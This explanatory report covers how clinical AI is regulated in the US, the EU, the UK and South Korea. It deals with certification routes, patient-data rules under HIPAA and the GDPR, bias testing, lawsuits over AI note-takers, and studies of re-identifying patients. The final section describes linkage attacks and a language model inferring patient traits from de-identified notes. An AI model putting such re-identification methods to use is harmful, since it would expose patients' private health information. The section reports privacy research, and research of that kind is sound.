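# Rules and certification for clinical AI: privacy, bias, explanation and agreement with expert judgement

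## What is clinical AI, and who can set rules for it?

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to inform or carry out the diagnosis, treatment or monitoring of patients. Developers assemble many examples, such as chest X-rays labelled with diagnoses, and an algorithm adjusts the software's internal settings until its answers fit the examples, so nobody writes out the rules that turn a scan into a diagnosis. Radiology uses these programs most, but they are now found in most branches of medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs and medical devices companies may sell in the United States. It had authorised almost 1,000 AI-enabled devices by January 2025, according to *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), and the number has risen since.

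Clinical AI programs differ a great deal. A patient with unexplained bleeding swallows a capsule containing a tiny camera, which photographs the gut tens of thousands of times, and software picks out the frames a gastroenterologist should see. On a hospital ward, another program uses each patient's electronic record (pulse, blood results, age, earlier illnesses) to calculate a risk score for sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within days. At home, someone describes a chest pain to a chatbot, which gives advice on whether to see a doctor. The chatbot uses generative AI, which produces open-ended text, images or other content.

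All of these raise problems of privacy, bias and explanation, though not to the same degree. The privacy problem is clearest with the chatbot, because its user gives intimate facts to a company, but the developers of the capsule software also needed thousands of other people's images, and the sepsis score uses the whole record. Bias here means systematic error that makes a system perform worse for some patients or settings than for others. It is hard to see from the bedside. For example, a sepsis score built on one city hospital's patients may miss more cases in a rural hospital, and no single wrong score would reveal this. An explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output for a particular patient. The capsule software needs little explanation because the doctor can look at the frame, but a nurse who sees "87" beside a patient's name has nothing to check. The Congressional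 Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care*, a report for members of the US Congress, lists bias, lack of transparency and privacy among the problems that lawmakers may have to address.

Clinicians usually also demand that the software agree with experts. If several experienced gastroenterologists see a bleeding lesion in a frame, the software should flag it too. The usefulness of this requirement depends on how well the experts agree with one another and whether anyone can establish the truth without relying on their opinion.

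Evaluators mostly use two numbers, sensitivity and specificity, to score software against any such reference. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the test clears. Suppose a ward system scores 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have sepsis, and flags 40 of the 50. Its sensitivity is 40/50, or 80%. Of the other 950 patients it clears 855, so its specificity is 855/950, or 90%. That leaves 95 false alarms and 40 true ones, so a nurse who answers an alarm will find sepsis about three times in ten. If the hospital lowers the score at which the alarm sounds, the system will catch more of the 50 but also send nurses to more patients who don't have sepsis.

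Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the system gets right, is the more familiar figure but also the more misleading one. In this example it is 895 out of 1,000, or 89.5%. A program that never raised an alarm would score 95% while missing every case. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, a US association of health systems and technology companies, asked in Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026) whether 95% accuracy in a sepsis algorithm would be good enough, or 80%, or 70%, and said that nobody knows. The question can't be answered in terms of accuracy alone. A regulator would have to set sensitivity and specificity separately, and so decide how many false alarms to accept for each case caught.

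### When software counts as a medical device

Whether a regulator sees such figures before the software is used on patients depends mostly on whether the software is classed as a medical device. A medical device is a product, software included, that the law regulates because its maker intends it for a medical purpose. In US law those purposes are the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease. The EU definition explicitly includes software and adds monitoring, prediction and prognosis, so it clearly covers a sepsis score.

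Whether software is a medical device depends mainly on its intended use, meaning the purpose, patients and users for which the maker offers it, and much less on what the code can do. A company that offers a chatbot for drafting emails and answering general questions is not selling a device, even if many people ask it about their chest pains. If the company put the same model into an app and advertised it as a way to find out whether chest pain needs an ambulance, it would be selling one. Regulators infer the intended use from labels, instructions and advertising, so a maker can move a product into or out of device law partly by its choice of words. The intended use also determines what the maker has to prove. Evidence that software finds bleeding in adults' capsule endoscopy images does not cover its use on children.

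The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that developers can find it hard to tell whether their software counts as a medical device. Congress has excluded from that definition some decision support software, which gives clinicians recommendations about a particular patient.

### Law, guidance, standards and certificates

Laws are binding, so a regulator can force a device off the market if a company sells it without the required authorisation. Guidance is a regulator's published view of how to meet the law, and is not binding by itself. The FDA, as quoted by the law firm Knobbe Martens, states that its guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". Companies mostly follow them anyway, because the officials who wrote the guidance also review the applications, and a company that takes a different approach has to justify it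 from scratch.

The FDA can also change whether it oversees a whole group of products by revising its guidance on its own. In 2022 it issued guidance that brought software for predicting sepsis or stroke under its oversight, Healthcare Dive reported. In January 2026 it changed its guidance without advance notice and exempted some decision support tools, according to MedTech Dive. Congress did not change the underlying statute in between.

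Technical standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, whose ISO 13485 describes how a device maker should manage quality. A standard is voluntary until a law gives it some effect. In the EU, for example, if a maker conforms to a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the maker meets the corresponding legal requirement.

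Certification is a statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a stated standard. Most clinical software must by law have a certificate before it can be sold in the EU, but hospitals can choose whether to seek one for the way they manage AI.

### The United States

The FDA sorts devices by risk into three classes. Class I includes products such as bandages, class II includes most AI software, and class III includes devices whose failure could kill, such as implanted pacemakers. New devices reach the market by three main routes.

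In a 510(k), the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already lawfully on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and the new product must use either the same technology or a different one that raises no new questions of safety and effectiveness. The predicate may itself have entered the market by comparison with an older device. A 510(k) clearance therefore means that the software is about as safe and effective as the predicate, but doesn't necessarily mean that a trial has shown better outcomes for patients.

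The De Novo route serves products of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. The maker must make its case without a comparison, and the FDA, if satisfied, creates a new device type and attaches "special controls", requirements that every later product of the type must meet. The capsule software took this route. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) records that the agency put the first such product in class II in December 2023 and wrote the classification into its regulations on 30 November 2026, with controls against risks that include algorithm failure and false positives. Any competitor can now file a 510(k) using the 2023 product as a predicate.

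Premarket approval is for class III devices. The maker must provide reasonable assurance, usually through its own clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective. Hardly any AI devices take this route. A commercial guide, *FDA guidance on AI in medical devices*, estimates that about 96–97% of AI devices go through 510(k), 2–3% through De Novo and under 1% through premarket approval. These figures are unofficial and the exact percentages are not very reliable, but their order of magnitude fits a field in which most products are class II. The guide also describes the clinical evidence in 510(k) files as often limited.

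The FDA's fullest account of what it expects for AI is a 67-page draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, published in January 2025. According to Al-Faruque's *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (2025), the agency asks makers to plan for the product's whole life, from data and design to the user interface and risk management. The draft also covers bias, transparency (giving users understandable information about a system) and monitoring after sale, since a model may drift, or become less accurate over time.

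The FDA has not finalised this draft guidance. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* placed the final version on the B-list, which holds documents that the agency will publish if resources permit. In April 2026 Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, said that staff were reviewing comments and planned to issue a final text, MedTech Dive reported. On 1 October the agency moved the document up to its top priorities for the fiscal year that ends in September 2027, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). It was still a draft in early December 2026, so makers have a good idea of what reviewers want but no final text to hold them to. A separate FDA guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final, but it covers only how a maker can get the agency's agreement in advance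 to specified later changes in a model.

Rules for chatbots are less developed. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments, and draft guidance is among its priorities for fiscal 2027. *This Week at FDA*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), reported that a senator released draft legislation in October that would give the agency new powers over AI if Congress passed it.

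The FDA regulates clinical AI products but has much less say over how hospitals use them. Hospitals are also subject to other federal bodies. The Office for Civil Rights enforces health privacy law and bans on discrimination, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services sets conditions for the public insurance money on which most hospitals depend. No comprehensive federal law on medical AI coordinates these rules, and states have been passing their own. Tanner counts more than 280 health AI bills in state legislatures in the first half of 2026, and 33 that had become law, in 22 states, by the end of July.

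States also license the people who practise medicine, which matters once software starts to do a clinician's work. Utah is running a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic helps renew existing prescriptions, with a licensed practitioner authorising every request in the first phase. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board recommended that the state suspend the programme pending further discussion, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. Device law does little to settle this dispute, because the board and the pilot's backers disagree about what counts as practising medicine.

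### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Under its rule for software, a product that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default, in IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. On a strict reading, the sepsis score belongs near the top. A parallel regulation, with classes A to D, covers tests on samples such as blood.

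In the EU, makers of most class I devices certify their own products. For class IIa and above, the maker needs a notified body, an organisation authorised to assess medical devices before they are sold. Notified bodies are mostly private companies, and the maker pays their fee. They examine the maker's quality system and technical file and issue the certificate the product needs to carry the CE mark and be sold in the EU. The United States has no general system of this kind, and the FDA's own staff decide most applications.

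The AI Act, a general EU law on artificial intelligence from 2024, adds a second layer of rules. It sorts AI systems by risk and puts the heaviest continuing duties on high-risk ones. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws on a list that includes the device regulations, and if the product needs a third-party assessment. The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that most medical AI is automatically high-risk because it needs assessment by a notified body. The maker then has duties on data governance, risk management, technical documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and monitoring after sale.

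Those duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. During the negotiations, Parliament wanted to move the device regulations to a different part of the list, which would have left AI requirements to device law. The deal reached on 7 May 2026 did not include that change, so devices stay under the high-risk duties, but the date moves to 2 August 2028. AI in machines need only satisfy the safety rules for machines, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* sets out. Device makers had asked for the same arrangement for their products.

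The deal is now law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June, and its position corresponds to the final act (European Parliament, 2026). The Council, where national governments sit, had approved it by 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The regulation was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research note updated in October, confirms the date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

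The amendments relax the rules in two ways. The Commission may now limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already imposes an equivalent one. Until it does, makers must meet both. The definition of "safety component" is also narrower. A feature that only assists the user or improves a scanner's efficiency no longer makes a product high-risk, unless its failure would endanger health. This second change doesn't affect the sepsis score, because the score is the device itself and not a component of one.

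Missing standards were a major reason for the delay. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies for a set covering high-risk AI by April 2025, then by August 2025, and they missed both dates. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

Device makers call the arrangement double regulation. MedTech Europe (2026), their trade association, wanted the AI requirements written into the device regulations so that companies would face one set of rules. The objection is strongest where the AI requirements overlap with device law, which already requires risk management, a technical file and surveillance after sale. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, goes further in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive in themselves and calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than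 real", a way to gain time.

The case for keeping the duties is on the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The Commission argues that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system produced a given output, which makes unfair treatment difficult to detect, and that existing law gives some protection but not enough. Its examples are hiring and public benefits, where no notified body checks the systems, so the argument applies only partly to medicine. It applies best to data governance and logging. Device law requires a maker to prove that the product is safe and performs as claimed, but it has far fewer rules about whose records went into the training set. If the Commission used its new power and compared the two laws requirement by requirement, much of the dispute would narrow to data governance and logging.

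A separate proposal could supersede all this. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of the device regulations, COM(2025) 1023, which would make them the main framework for medical AI and leave the AI Act a limited role. In June 2026 MedTech Europe described that revision as ongoing. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that speakers at a Barcelona conference in November were still calling for a more streamlined EU framework. Until Parliament and the Council adopt a reform, a maker planning for 2028 has to plan for both the device regulations and the AI Act.

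### The United Kingdom and South Korea

In Great Britain, medical software still falls under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives and leave much of it in the lowest class, where makers assess their own products. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has planned for years to move such software into higher classes. It has also run a trial scheme, the AI Airlock, in which it works with makers on the regulatory problems of a few real products, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in health care. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reported that in October 2026 UK and US officials were still describing their frameworks for generative AI as work in progress. Great Britain also accepts devices with the EU's CE mark, so many of its patients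 already encounter software that a European notified body has assessed.

South Korea acted earlier on generative AI. In January 2025 its Ministry of Food and Drug Safety published guidelines on the approval and review of generative AI medical devices, which it described as the first of their kind in the world. They set out what makers should submit on a product's performance and clinical value. The guidelines are not binding, but the Digital Medical Products Act, a separate statute for software-based devices that took effect the same month, is. A general AI law followed in January 2026, so Korean makers, too, now face both a device law and an AI law. The AI law classes medical devices as "high-impact" uses of AI and imposes duties such as risk management, explanation and human oversight, although the government said it would hold back fines for at least the first year.

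### Tools that hospitals build for themselves

Large hospitals also employ data scientists who train models on the hospital's own records, and a sepsis score built in-house may be used on the wards without outside review. The EU's Medical Device Regulation exempts devices that a health institution makes and uses in-house from most requirements. To qualify, the hospital must not transfer the device to another legal entity, must manage its quality, and must justify why no equivalent product on the market would do. No notified body assesses such a tool, so the AI Act's high-risk rule for products would not seem to apply to it either. US practice is less explicit. The FDA's system focuses on products that companies market, and hospitals commonly run their own models without applying for anything.

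Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA who works at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wants Congress to settle how clinical AI is regulated. In a 2026 opinion piece in *JAMA Health Forum*, he argued that AI models developed and used by academic medical centres need a specific framework, and that the law should neither treat them as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts who spoke to RAPS for *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the plan. In *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, published in the same journal in February 2025, he objected that if the FDA treats software as a device because its analysis is sophisticated, it could impede or even block the use of such tools inside patients' electronic records, where they can combine many streams of data.

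This argument has some merit. A hospital that trains a model on its own patients can check it against those patients every month and correct it, and a review process designed for finished products handles constant revision badly. But a missed case of sepsis does the same harm whoever wrote the code, and a hospital that evaluates its own model has reasons to be lenient. The boundary would also be awkward to draw. Academic centres have the statisticians to monitor a model, but the smaller hospitals likely to ask for a copy mostly do not. If a smaller hospital used a copy, the model would no longer be one that an academic centre both develops and uses, and Congress would have to decide whether it had become a commercial device.

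## What may be done with patient data to build and run clinical AI?

Suppose a 67-year-old woman goes into hospital with pneumonia and develops sepsis on the second night. Her record holds her name and address, her ethnicity, hourly pulse and blood pressure readings, blood results, the nurses' typed notes and the time a doctor started antibiotics. The hospital uses all of this to treat her. Later, a developer may want to use the record to train a sepsis score, and someone may want to use it to check whether the score misses more cases in some ethnic groups than others. While she is still on the ward, her doctor may also send parts of the record, or a recording of a conversation with her, to an AI company's servers.

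The main US statute, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), regulates certain holders of health data. It binds "covered entities", which are health insurers, the clearinghouses that process medical bills, and the doctors and hospitals that bill electronically, as nearly all do. It also binds their "business associates", the outside suppliers that handle patient data for them. A company that is neither can hold the same record with no HIPAA duties. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, applies according to the data rather than the type of holder, so it imposes duties on almost any organisation that handles the record.

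### Treating the patient

HIPAA lets a hospital use and share identifiable records without the patient's permission for treatment, payment and "health care operations", which roughly means running and improving the hospital. Calculating a patient's sepsis score is treatment, so it doesn't require permission. The hospital does need the patient's written permission, which HIPAA calls an authorisation, for purposes further from their care, such as most marketing, selling their record and much research.

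Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of health data, along with data on ethnic origin, genetics, sexual orientation and a few other "special categories", unless an exception applies. A hospital needs one of these exceptions and also a legal basis under Article 6. For care, the exception covers diagnosis and treatment by professionals bound to secrecy, and the legal basis in a public hospital is usually its public task, neither of which depends on the patient's consent.

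Anyone who processes health data on a large scale must also carry out a data protection impact assessment. Before the hospital switches on the sepsis score, it writes down what the software does with the data, why the software needs them, what could go wrong for patients and how the hospital will reduce those risks. If a high risk remains, the hospital must consult the national data protection authority. Patients have certain rights to an explanation when a decision about them is automated.

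### Training a model

In the United States, the rules depend on who trains the model and for whom. A hospital that trains a model on its own records to improve its own care can often treat the work as health care operations, which include quality improvement. If the main aim is to produce knowledge that others can use, the work is research, and the hospital needs each patient's authorisation or a waiver from a review board. The board must find that the risk to privacy is minimal and that the study would be impracticable without the waiver.

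A commercial developer has less freedom than a hospital to use patient records. It can become the hospital's business associate, but then it may use the records only as the contract allows, and with narrow exceptions the contract can't allow anything that HIPAA would forbid the hospital to do. One exception covers the developer's own "management and administration", and lawyers disagree about whether that includes improving a product.

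Much commercial training therefore relies on de-identification, which means removing or altering data so that records no longer reasonably identify a patient. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) recognises two methods in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*. Under one, Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, addresses (the first three digits of a postcode may stay if enough people live there), all dates except the year, ages over 89, phone and record numbers, device serial numbers, internet addresses, voiceprints, full-face photographs and any other unique code. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify the patient.

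Under Expert Determination, a statistician or similar specialist examines the data and certifies that the risk of identification is "very small", the rule's wording as quoted on consultant John D. Cook's page *HIPAA De-identification Expert*. The rule does not set a numerical threshold. Developers choose this route when Safe Harbor would remove something they need, such as the dates of an outbreak.

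Safe Harbor would require removing the woman's name, street and admission date. Her age, ethnicity, blood results and, as developers usually read the rule, the hours between admission and antibiotics could stay. The nurses' notes are harder to clean. HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) applies the same standard to free text as to database fields, so someone would have to find and remove her daughter's phone number from the notes.

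Once a patient's data are de-identified, HIPAA's privacy rule no longer protects them, as TechTarget's *De-Identification of PHI According to the HIPAA Privacy Rule* explains. The hospital may sell the data without telling the patient, although some states add conditions. California, for example, requires the sale contract to forbid re-identification. How well de-identification hides a patient's identity is disputed.

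The GDPR has no equivalent of HIPAA's checklist of 18 identifiers to remove. It exempts data only if they are anonymous, meaning that nobody could identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used. An hour-by-hour account of one patient's stay may not be anonymous even with all 18 identifiers removed. If the hospital replaces the patient's name with a code, the data are pseudonymised and remain personal, at least for anyone who can obtain the key. The EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that coded data may not be personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to link them back to a person.

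A developer with personal data needs an Article 9 exception, usually explicit consent or scientific research. The research exception must be based on EU or national law, and member states may add their own conditions for health data. A company that wants records from French, German and Finnish hospitals may therefore face three procedures.

The best-known case on whether a use of patient data counts as care or software development arose in Britain under pre-GDPR law. In 2015 the Royal Free London, a National Health Service (NHS) trust, began sending identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, Google's AI company, to test Streams, an app that warned clinicians of acute kidney injury. Streams used a standard NHS formula, not machine learning. The trust argued that the app served direct care, for which clinicians can rely on a patient's implied consent. But the trust transferred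 the records so that DeepMind could test the software, and most of the patients did not have a kidney injury.

In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, ruled that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act because patients had not been told enough and would not have expected this use. She imposed no fine, but the trust had to carry out an impact assessment and commission an audit. The ruling was against the trust because the trust controlled the data and DeepMind only processed them on its instructions. A later claim for compensation on behalf of all the patients failed in the Court of Appeal in December 2024.

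An American hospital might well have done the same thing lawfully, as health care operations under a business associate contract. When reporters revealed in 2019 that the hospital chain Ascension was sending Google identifiable patient records, Ascension defended the project on those grounds.

#### The European Health Data Space

The EU has since adopted a separate route for reusing records, the European Health Data Space, in *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025). Each country sets up a health data access body, and developers apply to it for a permit. The permitted purposes include research, which under the regulation covers training and testing algorithms for medical devices. A&O Shearman's *European Health Data Space Regulation sets requirements for electronic health record systems* lists some of the conditions: the data must be necessary and proportionate to the purpose, and the applicant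 must have a legal basis and suitable expertise. Fines for breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

Hospitals must hand over the data that a permit covers. The developer receives the data in anonymised form, or in pseudonymised form if it can show that anonymised data would not be sufficient. It must work on the data inside a secure computing environment and may export only anonymous results. Someone will have to decide whether a trained model counts as an anonymous result. A developer that wants records from several countries needs to submit only one application, according to Arnold & Porter's *European Health Data Space Regulation Published* (2025). Patients do not have to consent to this use of their data, but they can opt out.

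None of this is available yet. The regulation entered into force in March 2025 and applies in general from 26 March 2027, but its chapter on reuse applies only from 26 March 2029. According to Chambers' *Final EHDS Regulation Adopted*, reuse of some categories, such as genomic data, follows in March 2031. A developer who wants records for a product launch in 2028 still has to negotiate access country by country.

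#### The proposed change to the GDPR

A second part of the Digital Omnibus, separate from the AI Act amendments that are already law, would amend the GDPR. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a new Article 88bis that would let companies process personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of their "legitimate interest", without consent. Many companies already rely on that basis, but its legality is contested. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow.

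The Vienna campaign group noyb calls the plan "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026) and argues that companies could use almost any personal data they hold with virtually no limits. That probably overstates the effect on hospital records, because legitimate interest is an Article 6 basis and health data also need an Article 9 exception. The Commission's original draft included a new Article 9 exception for AI, but it was written for sensitive data that slip into a training set despite efforts to keep them out. It would be of little use to the developer of a sepsis score, whose whole training set is health data. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Council's text also has provisions to allow sensitive data in AI training, with new safeguards. The final wording of those provisions therefore matters more to hospitals than Article 88bis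 does. The Council also rejected the Commission's attempt to narrow the definition of personal data.

### Testing a model for bias

Testing whether a sepsis score misses more cases among South Asian patients, for example, requires knowing which patients are South Asian. Privacy law generally pushes developers to collect as little data as they can, but they can't run this test if they haven't collected ethnicity.

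The conflict is mild in the United States. Ethnicity is not among the 18 identifiers, so a de-identified data set can include it, and a hospital that checks its own software can treat the work as quality improvement. In the EU, ethnic origin is a special category of data, and the GDPR's own exceptions do not mention bias testing. Age and sex are not special categories, so a developer who may lawfully use the records can compare men with women without a further exception.

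The AI Act of 2024 supplied the missing exception in Article 10(5). Providers, the Act's word for developers, could "exceptionally" process special categories of data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, on six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- the provider limits reuse and applies strong security, including pseudonymisation;
- only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it;
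- no other party receives the data or gains access to them;
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- the provider records why the processing was strictly necessary.

The 2026 amendments moved the exception into a new Article 4a and kept its conditions (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 4a*). The main change is that the exception now also covers deployers of high-risk systems (the organisations that use them) and both providers and deployers of AI that is not high-risk. So a hospital can test a sepsis score by ethnicity whether it bought the score or built it. The reason given in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is that a deployer's own actions can also cause bias. For instance, a ward that lowers or raises the score at which the alarm sounds may change which patients the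 software misses.

Article 10(5) was part of the high-risk duties, which now start in August 2028 for medical devices. The preamble states that providers should be able to rely on Article 4a before then, so that they can test while they prepare.

The Commission had proposed requiring only that processing be "necessary". In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the standard at "strictly necessary", the National Law Review reported, and both Parliament and the Council insisted on this in the final text, according to Cuatrecasas. Article 4a also states that it does not oblige the deployers and other providers who gained the exception to test.

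The ban on sharing looks like the most awkward condition for medicine. The ward in the earlier example has 50 cases of sepsis among 1,000 patients. If 6% of the patients belong to one ethnic group, the hospital has about three cases from that group, and a single missed case changes the group's sensitivity by 33 percentage points. Twenty such hospitals would together have about 60 cases, enough to be usable, but on a plain reading Article 4a doesn't let them pool the records. Each hospital could count its own cases and share only the totals, which works for a simple comparison of sensitivity but less well for finding out why the software fails.

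The deletion rule has a similar drawback. A hospital that has fixed one version of a model and deleted the data has to assemble a new set to check the next version. An exception for processing data also doesn't help when the data was never recorded, and French and German hospitals generally don't record a patient's ethnicity.

### Sending the record to an outside service during care

A US hospital that sends the woman's record to an AI company needs a business associate agreement with the company. The agreement limits the company to using the data for the agreed purposes and requires it to secure the data, report breaches and bind its subcontractors to the same terms. HIPAA then does not require the hospital to ask her permission.

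This issue now arises with AI note-takers, also called ambient scribes, which record a consultation, transcribe it and draft the clinical note. In an article about a lawsuit over the widely used note-taker Abridge, HIPAA Journal says that HIPAA does not require patient consent as long as the agreement is sound, and that the suit does not allege a HIPAA violation. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA. But HIPAA sets only a minimum, and stricter state laws still apply. California, for example, generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to its recording.

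In November 2025 a patient sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, alleging that it had used ambient AI to record his appointment that July without his consent. He learned of the recording when he read his notes, according to Becker's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. The complaint alleges that Sharp falsely documented patients' consent, de Marco (2025) reported in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*. If that is true, a note of consent in the chart does not prove that the patient was asked.

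A larger case followed on 8 April 2026, when patients brought a proposed class action in federal court against two more Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare. Hughes, in *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*, lists the laws they rely on: California's medical confidentiality act, its privacy act on recorded conversations, and the Federal Wiretap Act. The federal claim seems the hardest to win, because the Wiretap Act normally requires only one participant's consent, and the doctor is a participant. The patients therefore have to rely on an exception for recordings made to commit a crime or a civil wrong.

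The Californian claims may depend on whether courts see the supplier as a recording tool or as an eavesdropper. In earlier cases about website chat tools, some federal judges in California asked only whether the supplier had used the conversation for itself, while others asked whether it could have. Reuse for training is therefore important. Van Alstin (2026) reports in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* that a parent suing Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio alleges that Abridge took recordings of children's appointments and used them to improve its products. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations.

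In an early ruling against a patient, a judge in Washington State held that patients have no right to a copy of ambient AI recordings of their visits, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The judge reasoned that exam-room audio serves administrative purposes and is like a doctor's handwritten notes. So a patient who doubts what the software wrote may have no way to check it against what she said.

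Asking patients before recording them takes little effort, and a hospital that does so and accurately notes their answers removes most of the risk from recording. Training AI on the recordings is a separate question, because a patient who agrees to an AI note-taker has not clearly agreed to have their data used for training.

In the EU the AI company is usually a processor, which may handle the data only on the hospital's documented instructions. If it trains its own products on the recordings without such instructions, it becomes a controller, which is itself responsible for the data and needs its own legal basis and Article 9 exception. The hospital must tell patients who receives their data, and it needs a lawful ground for the transfer if the servers are in the United States. National law can be stricter. In Germany, recording a private conversation without permission is a crime.

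### Giving the record to a chatbot

The woman recovers, goes home and uses her HIPAA right to get a copy of her record. She pastes it into a general chatbot and asks what her blood results mean. HIPAA required the hospital to protect the record, but it does not cover what she gives the chatbot company, which is not a covered entity or, in this exchange, a business associate of one. HIPAA would apply if the hospital had supplied the same chatbot to her under a contract with the company.

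The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, covers part of the gap. It can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and its Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps outside HIPAA to tell users when someone obtains their data without their permission. It first used the rule in 2023, against GoodRx, a drug-discount service that had shared users' health information with advertisers, and obtained a $1.5 million penalty. But a deception case depends largely on a broken promise, and a company that trains on conversations breaks no promise if its privacy policy openly discloses the practice.

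Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 requires consent to collect consumer health data beyond what the requested service needs, and a separate signed authorisation to sell them. It also lets individuals sue. Nevada has a similar law, but only the state can enforce it. Elsewhere, what happens to the pasted record depends mainly on the company's terms.

In the EU, the GDPR generally requires a company to get a patient's explicit consent before processing their health data, and accepting general terms of service does not count. The patient can withdraw consent later. The company can then easily delete the file, but removing its influence from a model already trained on it is much harder.

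## Can patients be identified from de-identified records or trained models?

HIPAA exempts de-identified data, and the GDPR exempts anonymous data, on the assumption that nobody will in practice identify people from it. Researchers have tested that assumption on records for almost thirty years, and more recently on models trained on them.

### Linking records to names

Attackers usually re-identify patients by linking a data set that holds medical details without names to one that holds names, using a few facts that appear in both. In the classic demonstration, from the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency that insured state employees had released their hospital records without names but with each patient's sex, date of birth and ZIP code. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the Cambridge voter roll, which listed the same three facts beside each name, and used it to identify the record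 of the state's governor, William Weld. She later estimated that sex, birth date and ZIP code together uniquely identify 87% of Americans, although a recalculation from the 2000 census gave 63%.

Weld was easy to identify because newspapers had reported his collapse and hospital stay. The voter roll omitted many residents, so a match on it alone did not prove that the record was his. HIPAA's later Safe Harbor rule requires removing the full birth date and most of the ZIP code, so the same match would fail today.

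Few published attacks have targeted health data de-identified to a recognised standard. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* cites a review that found only six attacks on health data, one of which targeted data de-identified to such a standard. That attack re-identified about one patient in 7,700.

None of the six involved clinical notes, which are harder to de-identify than tables. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a New York hospital. They removed the identifiers with a standard program and trained a small language model to guess six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether they lived in a richer or poorer area, and the year and month of the note. Then they searched a patient database for people who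 fitted the guesses and picked one at random. At best they found the right patient 0.34% of the time, compared with 0.0091% for an attacker who always guessed the most common answer.

Removing identifiers from patients' notes made surprisingly little difference to some of a model's guesses about the patients. Jiang and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random person who has a trait above a random person who lacks it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). For the patient's borough, the model reached 0.83 on the original notes, 0.78 on the de-identified notes and 0.59 from the diagnosis alone.

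This attacker had large advantages, including thousands of notes with known answers and a database that contained every patient. But a real attacker might search social media instead of picking at random, so Jiang and colleagues treat 0.34% as a minimum. Their estimate that more than 800,000 people are exposed is unsound because it applies this rate to the whole urban population of the United States. The chance of picking the right person from a group falls as the group grows, and a national database would yield far larger groups than one hospital's.

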